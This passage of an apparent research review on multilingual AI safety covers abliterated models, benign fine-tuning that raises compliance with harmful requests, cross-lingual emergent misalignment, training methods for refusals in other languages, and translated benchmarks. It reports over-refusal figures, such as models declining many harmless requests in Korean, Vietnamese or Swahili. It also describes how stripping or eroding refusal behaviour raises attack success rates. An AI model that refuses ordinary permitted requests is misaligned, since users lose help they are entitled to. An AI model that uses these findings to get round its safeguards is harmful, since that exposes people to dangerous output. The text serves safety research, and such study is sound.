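$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L)$$

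The prompts for Safety Cost are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python process. Yoon and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three English collections and had GPT-4o translate them. GPT-5-mini compared each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time.

The term "cost" can mislead, because a judge with no preference would give a Safety Cost of 50%, not 0%. Below 50%, the aligned model is the more helpful one overall. The comparison with English is therefore more informative than the figure itself, and Yoon and colleagues call this difference the Marginal Safety Cost:

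$$\text{MSC}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

In Korean, the abliterated version of Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 82.22% of the harmful requests and the released version to 5.71%, a Safety Gain of 76.51 points. The English Safety Gain is 78.41 points (83.81 − 5.40). On the three collections of harmless prompts, the abliterated version's win rates in Korean were 38.2%, 33.0% and 41.5%, for an average Safety Cost of 37.6%. The English average is 17.5%, so the Marginal Safety Cost of Korean is 20.1 points. Gemma's alignment reduces unsafe answers almost as much in Korean as in English, but the aligned version's lead in helpfulness is much smaller in Korean.

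#### Protection by language

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from each released model, followed by the Safety Gain in points.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.9 / 22.5 | 6.7 / 59.4 | 5.4 / 78.4 | 6.7 / 72.1 |
| Chinese | 12.7 / 21.6 | 4.4 / 60.0 | 7.9 / 77.5 | 3.5 / 72.4 |
| Vietnamese | 16.2 / 18.7 | 9.2 / 58.1 | 8.3 / 76.8 | 7.9 / 69.5 |
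| Arabic | 15.2 / 18.4 | 3.2 / 60.0 | 8.3 / 76.2 | 7.0 / 70.2 |
| Korean | 12.7 / 16.8 | 6.0 / 61.3 | 5.7 / 76.5 | 10.2 / 65.1 |
| Thai | 8.9 / 25.1 | 3.2 / 56.8 | 3.5 / 79.0 | 6.7 / 70.5 |

The safety of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 varies little across the six languages. Llama 3.3's safety varies the most, with about twice as many unsafe answers in Vietnamese and Arabic as in English.

Yoon and colleagues instead single out Qwen3 as the model that leaves some users unprotected, because they think its safety mechanisms often don't activate outside English. The unsafe rates offer little support for this. Qwen3's rate is clearly higher than in English only for Korean, and it is lower for Chinese.

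The Safety Gains of different models are not comparable, because they depend on how much caution abliteration removed. The abliterated Gemma answered more than 80% of harmful requests unsafely in every language, but the abliterated Llama did so for only 30% to 35%. On one set of harmless English prompts, the abliterated Llama refused 8% and the original Llama 7%. Llama's "unaligned" version therefore still has much of its alignment.

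#### Loss of usefulness by language

These are the average Safety Costs in percent:

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

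Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently bear a higher Safety Cost. This is true of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. In Llama 3.3, the average difference from English is only 0.6 points, and in Qwen3 without written-out reasoning, every other language has a lower cost than English. In a second set of Qwen3 results, apparently with reasoning, the cost is higher than in English by about six points for Chinese and two for Thai.

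They also write that most non-English languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and higher cost. In these two tables, this applies to 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language. In six of those nine, the Safety Gain is less than three points below the English one.

The higher penalty in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 seems to come from how the models handle sensitive topics. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary requests, the average difference from English fell from 10.9 points to −0.1 for Qwen2.5 and from 19.3 to 6.2 for Gemma. Damage from abliteration is an unlikely cause, because it lowered Gemma's scores on ordinary tasks more in Korean (4.2 points) than in English (2.5), which should have made the abliterated version less attractive in Korean, not more.

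Answer length explains part of the difference, which shrinks to 8.0 points for Qwen2.5 and 13.3 for Gemma among pairs of answers with similar lengths. Translating the answers into English before judging barely changed the results, so the judge's handling of other languages matters less. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese also compared about 100 pairs. When neither called a tie, the speaker and the judge chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.

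#### Refusals and less informative answers

On the hardest of the three collections, Gemma refused 22% of the harmless requests in English, 33% in Korean and 53% in Vietnamese. A model can be about equally safe in two languages and still refuse many more harmless requests in one of them, if it separates harmful from harmless requests less well in that language. Suppose again that the harmfulness scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model's threshold for refusing catches 95% of the harmful requests. The model then refuses about 1% of harmless requests if the two averages are four standard deviations apart, 9% if they are three apart, and 36% if they are two apart. Yoon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

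Refusals account for less of the Safety Cost on the easier prompts. On OR-Bench, one of the other two collections, Gemma's refusal rate was 1% in English and 6% in Korean, while its Safety Cost was 7.5% in English and 33.0% in Korean. When both versions answered, the judge mostly preferred the one with more practical detail or wider coverage. In one English example about testing security cameras, the abliterated version of Qwen2.5 listed 14 checks and the aligned version listed 10.

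The judge's instructions may exaggerate the loss of usefulness. The instructions were to prefer the answer that gave more of what the user had asked for, and not to reward refusals. One of the supposedly harmless prompts asks for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. The judge counted Llama's refusal as a clear loss of usefulness, but some people would consider it reasonable.

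#### A controlled comparison with English safety data

The developers of the four models have not released their safety data, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models themselves. Both started from the pretrained Qwen3-8B and learned from the same 60,000 instruction examples, balanced across six languages. For one model, the researchers mixed in 20,000 more ordinary instruction examples in these languages, and for the other, 20,000 English safety examples.

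The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English, but 41.5% in Chinese, 43.8% in Vietnamese, 41.4% in Arabic and 39.5% in Thai. English safety data thus reduced usefulness only in English, as one would expect if the caution did not carry over. The two models also differed in the language and style of the extra examples, so safety is not the only possible cause. Korean is missing because the small models wrote broken Korean.

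Yoon and colleagues say this result supports abliteration as a measuring method, because the abliterated Qwen3-32B shows a similar pattern. The result does not directly support their main finding, which comes from Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 and goes in the opposite direction.

#### Thai in Llama 3.3

In Llama 3.3, Thai has the highest Safety Gain of the six languages and an unsafe rate close to that of English. Yoon and colleagues think this is because Thai is the only language in their comparison besides English that Llama 3.3 officially supports. They suggest that targeted alignment also lowers the Safety Cost. They describe the Thai cost as slightly higher than the English one, but in their figures it is 1.2 points lower.

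Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) lists Thai as one of the model's eight supported languages, along with English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi and Spanish. Microsoft's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct NIM microservice* warns developers not to use the model in other languages without further fine-tuning and controls. Official support could explain why Thai speakers get better protection than speakers of Vietnamese or Arabic.

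Language support alone does not explain Safety Cost and tells us little about Llama's usefulness in a language. In the full results, French has an average Safety Cost of 60.4%, the highest of any language tested in Llama and ten points above English, although both are supported. On the hardest prompts, Llama refused 33% of harmless requests in French and 10% in English. Chinese, which is unsupported, has the lowest Safety Cost.

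### Harmless fine-tuning in nine languages

Many developers fine-tune a released model for their own purposes, often in their own language. Earlier studies in English found that this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new data are harmless. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the effect depends on the language of the data.

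The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English prompts and answers, and checked by hand that none concerned safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They trained each model separately in each language, three times.

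They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W alone and adds a correction made from two much smaller sets of numbers, B and A:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank r sets how many numbers the correction needs, and the ratio α/r sets its strength. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers, but a correction with r = 8 needs only 32,000. The main experiments used a ratio of 8, which is fairly high, and some additional experiments used 2.

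The safety test, SORRY-Bench, has 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers reviewed every translated request and rewrote the inaccurate ones. The score is the model's attack success rate (ASR), which the researchers call its compliance rate. Hawkins and colleagues tested each model only in English and in the language of its fine-tuning data, so the experiment can't show how Portuguese training affects safety in Hindi, for example.

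#### Results by training and test language

The printed figures cover the smallest model in each family and three training languages:

| Model | Trained in | English test, before (%) | English test, after (%) | Test in training language, before (%) | Test in training language, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | 30.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
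| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | 83.2 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Training on the same 1,000 harmless examples more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in English but reduced Qwen's. After Hindi training, Llama complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. A developer who tested Llama in only one of these languages would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

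The largest relative increase occurred in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after Portuguese training as before. English training hardly changed its compliance with harmful English requests, and training in other languages generally lowered it. A developer who tested the Portuguese-trained model only in English would probably have missed the problem.

Compliance with harmful requests usually started lower outside English, which may partly explain such large increases. A model that writes poor Portuguese gives few usable harmful answers, and training in Portuguese may improve them. This explains the damage to English refusals less well. In one example, the Portuguese-trained versions of Gemma 3 1B answered an English request for bomb-making instructions in all three runs, while the English-trained versions never did.

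The size of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. With a ratio of 2, Portuguese training raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English to 36.8% and English training raised it to 44.1%, whereas Portuguese training had the larger effect in the main experiment. For Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese and Hindi training did more damage than English training at both settings.

#### Why capability scores did not reveal the change

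Hawkins and colleagues also gave the models TinyMMLU, a short version of a multiple-choice knowledge exam. The scores had no consistent relation to safety. In Gemma 3 1B, higher scores were associated with more harmful compliance. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose while scores fell, and in three of the other models compliance generally fell while scores stayed level or rose.

A model can do well on such an exam without having to comply with or refuse a request, so fine-tuning can change how readily it complies without changing its knowledge. Tests of ordinary helpfulness also missed the problem, because Gemma 3 1B complied with harmless requests about as often as before, even though its compliance with harmful requests had at least doubled in most training languages.

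For Qwen3 0.6B, the capability test results did suggest a problem. The model also complied with fewer harmless requests after training, so its lower harmful compliance may mean it was breaking down. The same problem appeared more widely when the researchers made several passes through the data instead of one. After five passes, harmful compliance often fell to zero, which they interpret as a collapse of the models' abilities.

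#### Models, languages and the size of the internal change

Harmful compliance tended to increase more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. Hawkins and colleagues ranked the nine languages by the amount of text and labelled data available online and compared this ranking with the change in compliance in the training language. The correlation was positive in all six models, and significant in Llama 3.2 1B (ρ = 0.84) and Gemma 3 1B (ρ = 0.70). This pattern may again reflect the models' ability to write usable answers. Data quality also plays a part, since native speakers judged 17% of the Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in the other languages.

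The researchers also measured how far training moved the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, although the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original level of safety. Small shifts were associated with more compliance in both Llama models and with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. With only nine languages per model, these results describe the pattern more than they explain it. Oppong and colleagues, who studied such internal signals in African languages, also recommend that safety training account for differences between model architectures.

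The effect also appears in larger models. In a smaller experiment with English and Hindi data and the gentler setting, Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant with harmful English requests, while the 8B and 14B Qwen models became less compliant. This time, English data damaged Llama more than Hindi data did.

Training on safety data can also make models less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports this result for an attempt to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini into Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, using about 28,000 prompts from XSafety.

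### Harmful English text and misalignment in eight languages

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether this carries over between languages. The researchers fine-tuned 3.35-billion-parameter models from the Tiny Aya family on harmful English text, then looked for misaligned behaviour in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

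The effect appeared in all eight languages, though to different degrees. There were also signs of a shared direction of misalignment inside the network, and the effect was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with that direction. This evidence comes from a single family of small models, but it suggests that shared representations, which can carry English refusals into Portuguese, may also carry over harmful behavior learned in English.

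### Refusal figures in developers' system cards

For commercial models, outsiders depend largely on the system cards or model cards that developers publish with a release. Google DeepMind's cards from early 2026 include a multilingual safety test, but the results tables combine all the languages into one figure. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change of +0.11% from Gemini 3 Pro, and the *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* reports a change of −1.84% from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A negative number appears to mean fewer violations, since Google DeepMind describes the newer Flash-Lite as the safer model.

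A combined figure can hide a large rise in a single language, as can the averages that Yong and colleagues re-examined. Google DeepMind has since released newer models, and it lists model cards for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

Anthropic's main safety findings for two recent models also cover requests as a whole, so they don't show how either model behaves in a particular language, such as Portuguese or Hindi. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and refused few harmless requests. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

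Testing a model's knowledge in many languages is no substitute for directly testing the task it is meant to do. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) gives results on a knowledge exam in 14 languages for models meant to classify content according to a safety policy. OpenAI notes that the exam does not directly test how well the models classify content.

Developers can study how their models behave in different languages. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and that it questioned assumptions and corrected details more often in English and Russian.

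## Methods for extending English safety training to other languages

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili can train it on Swahili refusals, as the RefusEU experiments did for European languages. Getting good data is a bigger obstacle than paying for it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* puts the cost of having GPT-4o write preference pairs for its training prompts at about $1,200, but machine translations into low-resource languages often contain errors, and a well-aligned model may refuse to translate a harmful prompt at all.

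Four methods from 2025 and 2026 try to get around this. They differ in the text they need in the target language and in what they take from English:

| Method | Text needed in the target language | What it takes from English |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap optimisation (MPO) | Translated prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer | How strongly the model favours safe answers |
| Consistency loss | Translated prompts | Preference pairs, and the way the model represents each prompt |
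| Self-distillation | Translated prompts | The model's own reasoning about the English prompt |
| Templates | Prompts and answers, both written by language models | A list of harmful requests |

### Matching the reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measure how strongly a model favours a safe answer y_w over an unsafe answer y_l to the same prompt x. They call this the reward gap. In language t it is

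$$\mathrm{RG}^t = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The division by length is necessary because every extra token makes an answer less probable, and unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. When the researchers left it out, the trained model was less safe than the original.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as a typical token of the unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. The attack success rate on the same 100 prompts was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili.

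MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each target language close to the gap in its dominant language d, usually English:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \left(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^d\right)^2$$

A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English gap, and β is a scaling factor. If β is 1, the average Swahili gap of 0.05 gives a loss of (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. Raising the gap to 1.00 reduces the loss to 0.34, and matching the English gap of 1.58 reduces it to zero. If the Swahili gap rises above the English one, MPO training lowers it again, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

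A second term penalises changes to the model's hidden states for English prompts. Without it, the model became slightly safer but followed instructions less well.

MPO and DPO used the same training data, 100 English preference pairs and their Google translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages.

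| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After DPO | After MPO | Gemma 2 9B, before | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 | 20.3 | 23.8 | 16.5 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 7.9 |

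DPO hardly changed Llama's result in Swahili, while MPO removed more than two thirds of the failures. General ability changed little. In the six target languages, Llama's average score went from 45.4% to 44.7% on a knowledge exam and from 40.1% to 44.7% on school mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage over DPO to the English gap, which is a cleaner signal than the translated pairs. To test this, they replaced the English gap with the Swahili gap as the target, and Llama's average ASR rose from 31.9% to 44.5%. Using 1.58 as the target for every prompt brought only limited gains, so varying the target from prompt to prompt seems to matter.

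### A shared direction for translated prompts

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only translated prompts, unlike MPO, which still needs translated answers. The method combines ordinary safety training on English answers with a second loss that makes the model represent the same prompt similarly in every language.

Two vectors are collinear if they lie on the same line through the origin, as (1, 2) and (2, 4) do. The researchers measure how close a prompt's representations in different languages are to being collinear using singular values, which describe how much of a set of vectors lies along each of several perpendicular directions, listed from largest to smallest. Suppose the model represents a prompt as (1, 0) in English and (0.6, 0.8) in Swahili. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. For two vectors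 of length 1 with nonnegative cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), here 1.26 and 0.63. If the Swahili vector moves to (1, 0), making the two vectors collinear, the values become 1.41 and 0.

With m languages there are m singular values, σ₁ to σ_m, and the loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

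The loss falls as the first value grows relative to the others. When τ is 1, moving the Swahili vector onto the English one reduces the loss from 0.43 to 0.22. The full training loss is the DPO loss on English pairs plus a multiple of this loss.

The vectors come from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, so the method needs no answers in the target languages. If a Swahili prompt and its English version produce nearly the same hidden state, any behavior that DPO trains for that state should apply to both.

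The model's hidden state must still encode which language to answer in. It can do so because the loss acts only on a learned projection of the state, so the rest can differ between languages. However, the main results do not include language consistency.

The next table shows the percentage of safe answers to about 180 held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the training data.

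| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, before | English DPO | DPO and consistency | Gemma 2 9B, before | English DPO | DPO and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 | 41.1 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 95.0 |
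| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Average of all ten | 59.6 | 66.4 | 95.9 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 96.8 |

English DPO alone barely improved results for Swahili in Qwen or Kurdish in Gemma. Adding the consistency loss brought every language to at least 91%. It also helped in five languages absent from training (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese). In these languages, the average attack success rate against Qwen on MultiJail was 8.1% before training, 3.6% after English DPO and 0.5% with the added loss.

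Scores on an English knowledge exam barely changed. On a multilingual version, Qwen fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Applying the method at the final layer may have caused Qwen's drop. When Bu and colleagues applied it at middle-to-late layers instead, multilingual exam scores improved, but the safety gain was smaller.

### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation needs no ready-made answers, even in English. The student, which is the model being trained, receives only the harmful prompt, for example in Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the Bengali prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. Training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. Either the student or the teacher generates the answers used for this comparison, depending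 on the version of the method.

Some tokens matter more than others, since a refusal often depends on its first few words. The method therefore gives the token at position t the weight

$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log K}\right)\left(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\right)$$

H_t is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the teacher's probabilities over its K = 32 most likely tokens. The teacher's most likely token is y*_t, and p_S is the probability the student gives it. The weight is large where the teacher's entropy is low and the student gives the teacher's top token a low probability. If the first factor is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. For a filler word with a first factor of 0.3 and a student probability of 0.7, the weight is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

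The weighting helps, but most of the improvement comes from the rest of the training method. Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail was 21.2% before training, 3.3% after training without the weights and 2.0% after training with them.

The researchers trained on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. These are the ASRs in percent for the six MultiJail languages absent from training, using the version in which the student writes the answers:

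| Language | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Qwen3 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Vietnamese | 13.7 | 1.6 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 17.5 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 2.2 |
| Thai | 10.8 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Javanese | 39.4 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 16.8 |
| Swahili | 69.5 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 67.6 |

Qwen3's high attack success rate (ASR) in Swahili is mostly due to its inability to write the language. In the version where the teacher writes the answers, the ASR was 63.8%, with 57.1% of answers invalid and 6.7% unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English but could not write a usable refusal in Swahili, a skill that safety training can't supply.

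Llama's scores on multilingual knowledge and mathematics tests stayed level or rose slightly. Qwen3 gained nine points in mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safe answers produced almost the same gain, so the self-distillation method may not be the cause of the improvement.

The English reasoning was important. When the teacher instead received a finished refusal to copy, Llama's average ASR fell only to 11.6% and its knowledge score dropped from 48.2% to 18.6%. The researchers suspect that the student then learns a shortcut to the refusal. The full method depends on a model that already refuses reliably in English and on good translations of the prompts.

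### Templates filled in each language

*How I Aligned Your Model* produces large amounts of data in every language. A language model first turns an English prompt into a template by replacing the harmful words with labelled slots, as in the invented example "How do I hide [illegal drug] from my family?" The template is harmless while the slots are empty, so a model will translate it. The model then fills the slots directly in the target language.

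Filling the same slot with "birthday presents" gives a harmless request with almost the same wording, which can teach a model not to refuse too much. A third kind of filling uses local groups, events or institutions. Each original prompt has three templates per language, and each template has five harmful fillings, giving up to 15 harmful variants per language. This process turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, after judge models removed faulty ones.

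Fluent speakers with safety expertise gave 600 judgements in 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the refusals that the study counts as excessive may be reasonable.

The researchers trained four models: two versions of Apertus (open Swiss models), Olmo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned the models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts, and general instructions, then applied DPO to answers the models had written themselves. The safety test uses variants in 60 languages of 200 requests from HarmBench, an existing English collection. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

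| Model | ASR | Harmless requests refused | English knowledge exam | English school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 / 1.4 | 10.3 / 6.3 | 61.6 / 61.7 | 63.3 / 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 / 1.3 | 23.2 / 6.0 | 70.2 / 64.0 | 80.2 / 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 19.8 | 67.1 / 62.3 | 83.0 / 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 5.3 | 72.0 / 63.6 | 84.0 / 68.5 |

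The models became safer but lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics. The researchers suggest that the general instruction data may be partly responsible. Olmo also refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before.

The gains were almost as large in the sixteen test languages that were absent from training. On translated prompts, Llama's average attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in these languages and from 16.0% to 2.0% in the test languages used in training.

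Results in some languages were much worse than the average. The ASR of Apertus 8B in Zulu, which was not in the training data, fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. Before the training, Olmo may have been unable to write harmful answers in Amharic. In Swahili, its ASR fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%.

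### Different counts of the same failures

These figures do not show which method works best, because the studies count failures differently. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5 7B had an attack success rate of 30.8% on the Swahili prompts of MultiJail according to Bu and colleagues, and 99.1% according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. The second study counts invalid answers as successful attacks, which probably explains most of the difference.

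The counting rule also affects how large an improvement looks. Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant answers as failures too, and by their count MPO reduced Llama's average ASR in the five MultiJail languages other than English from 35.4% to 6.2%. *How I Aligned Your Model* retested the public MPO model on all nine non-English languages, counting only answers that gave unsafe help. By that count, the original Llama scored 3.3% and the MPO version 3.9%. MPO may therefore have replaced many irrelevant answers with proper refusals, which would still help users, without making harmful answers rarer.

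MPO also did less well when other researchers retrained it for comparison, whereas every new method came out ahead in its own developers' tests. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, MPO lowered Qwen's share of safe answers in English from 93.3% to 81.1% and left Swahili at 4.4%. They used the same training data for every method, which they note may have put some at a disadvantage.

The main results for the first three methods also leave out refusals of harmless requests, which neither the attack success rate nor a knowledge exam measures.

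### English behaviour as the target

Zhao and colleagues defend using English as the target by arguing that safety rules are universal, citing the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. This is convincing for a request such as how to build a bomb, which a model should refuse in any language. But MPO and self-distillation copy the model's behavior in English, which may differ from what the rules require.

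A model can be safer in another language than in English. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the original English HarmBench requests and 5.3% of the translated variants, a difference larger than the margins of error. On a second set of prompts the rates were close (6.7% and 5.6%), and Yoon and colleagues found the same model safer in English than in Vietnamese or Arabic. Where another language is safer, matching the English gap could make the model less safe in that language.

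The best target may also depend on the model. MPO worked better on Qwen2.5 with Chinese as the target than with English, but in the self-distillation experiments on Qwen3, English worked somewhat better than Chinese.

Models can also refuse too often in English. Apertus 8B refused 20.8% of harmless requests in English on the HarmBench variants, compared with an average of 10.3% across all languages, and 34.1% compared with 12.5% on the second set of prompts. Copying its English behaviour to other languages could make the model much less useful to people who speak them. Template training, which did not treat English as fixed, lowered the English figures to 6.2% and 7.0%. Gemma 3, however, refused more harmless requests in Korean and Vietnamese than in English in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, so its English behaviour would be the better one to copy.

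The assumption is weakest for local harms. If a model does not recognise a South-East Asian slur in an English prompt, its English reward gap for that prompt will be small, and a teacher model that reasons in English will not refuse it. All three methods that rely on translated prompts would then reproduce this failure in Malay or Thai.

The template study offers some evidence that local content matters. When only the filling of the slot changed and the wording stayed fixed, local and generic fillings produced harmful answers at about the same rate, but often for different requests. Fewer than half of the requests that produced a harmful answer with at least one kind of filling did so with both. A test with only translated prompts would have missed some of these failures.

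After template training, the average attack success rate against Apertus 8B on localised prompts fell from 10.5% to 0.1% in the training languages and from 13.7% to 0.1% in the others. The comparison does not include a model trained without the localised prompts, so something else may have caused the drop. The same process produced both the training and test prompts, which makes the test easier than one written independently.

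Even this method depends partly on English. A language model wrote the lists of local groups and events, and every harmful prompt is derived from an English one. The process can replace an English extremist group with a local one, but it can't add kinds of harm missing from the original English prompts.

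## Translated tests compared with locally written ones

The template experiments suggested that a safety test of only translated prompts misses some failures. Knowledge tests may have the same weakness. Several of the studies above used translated exams to check that safety training had not damaged a model, and developers use such exams to show how well a model works outside English.

The usual test is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions compiled from English sources. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US history.

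### Rankings of 29 models in five languages

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested whether translated MMLU can replace a native benchmark. They ran 29 models with 0.4 to 123 billion parameters on about 2,800 MMLU questions, machine-translated by DeepL into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They then ran the same models on six native benchmarks. This gave seven comparisons because one benchmark, INCLUDE, has separate Estonian and Lithuanian parts.

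| Native test | Content | Questions | Culturally specific (%) | Agreement with translated MMLU (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional licensing exams | 545 | 14 | 0.89 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 1,614 | 45 | 0.88 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Academic and professional exams | 534 | 69 | 0.87 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Quizzes from the public broadcaster | 3,600 | 86 | 0.85 |
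| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 668 | 95 | 0.82 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Academic and professional exams | 224 | 17 | 0.72 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 1,292 | 98 | 0.51 |

The fourth column is the share of questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. GPT-5.2 labelled the questions, and its labels matched the majority label of three native-speaking annotators on 90.6% of a 500-question sample.

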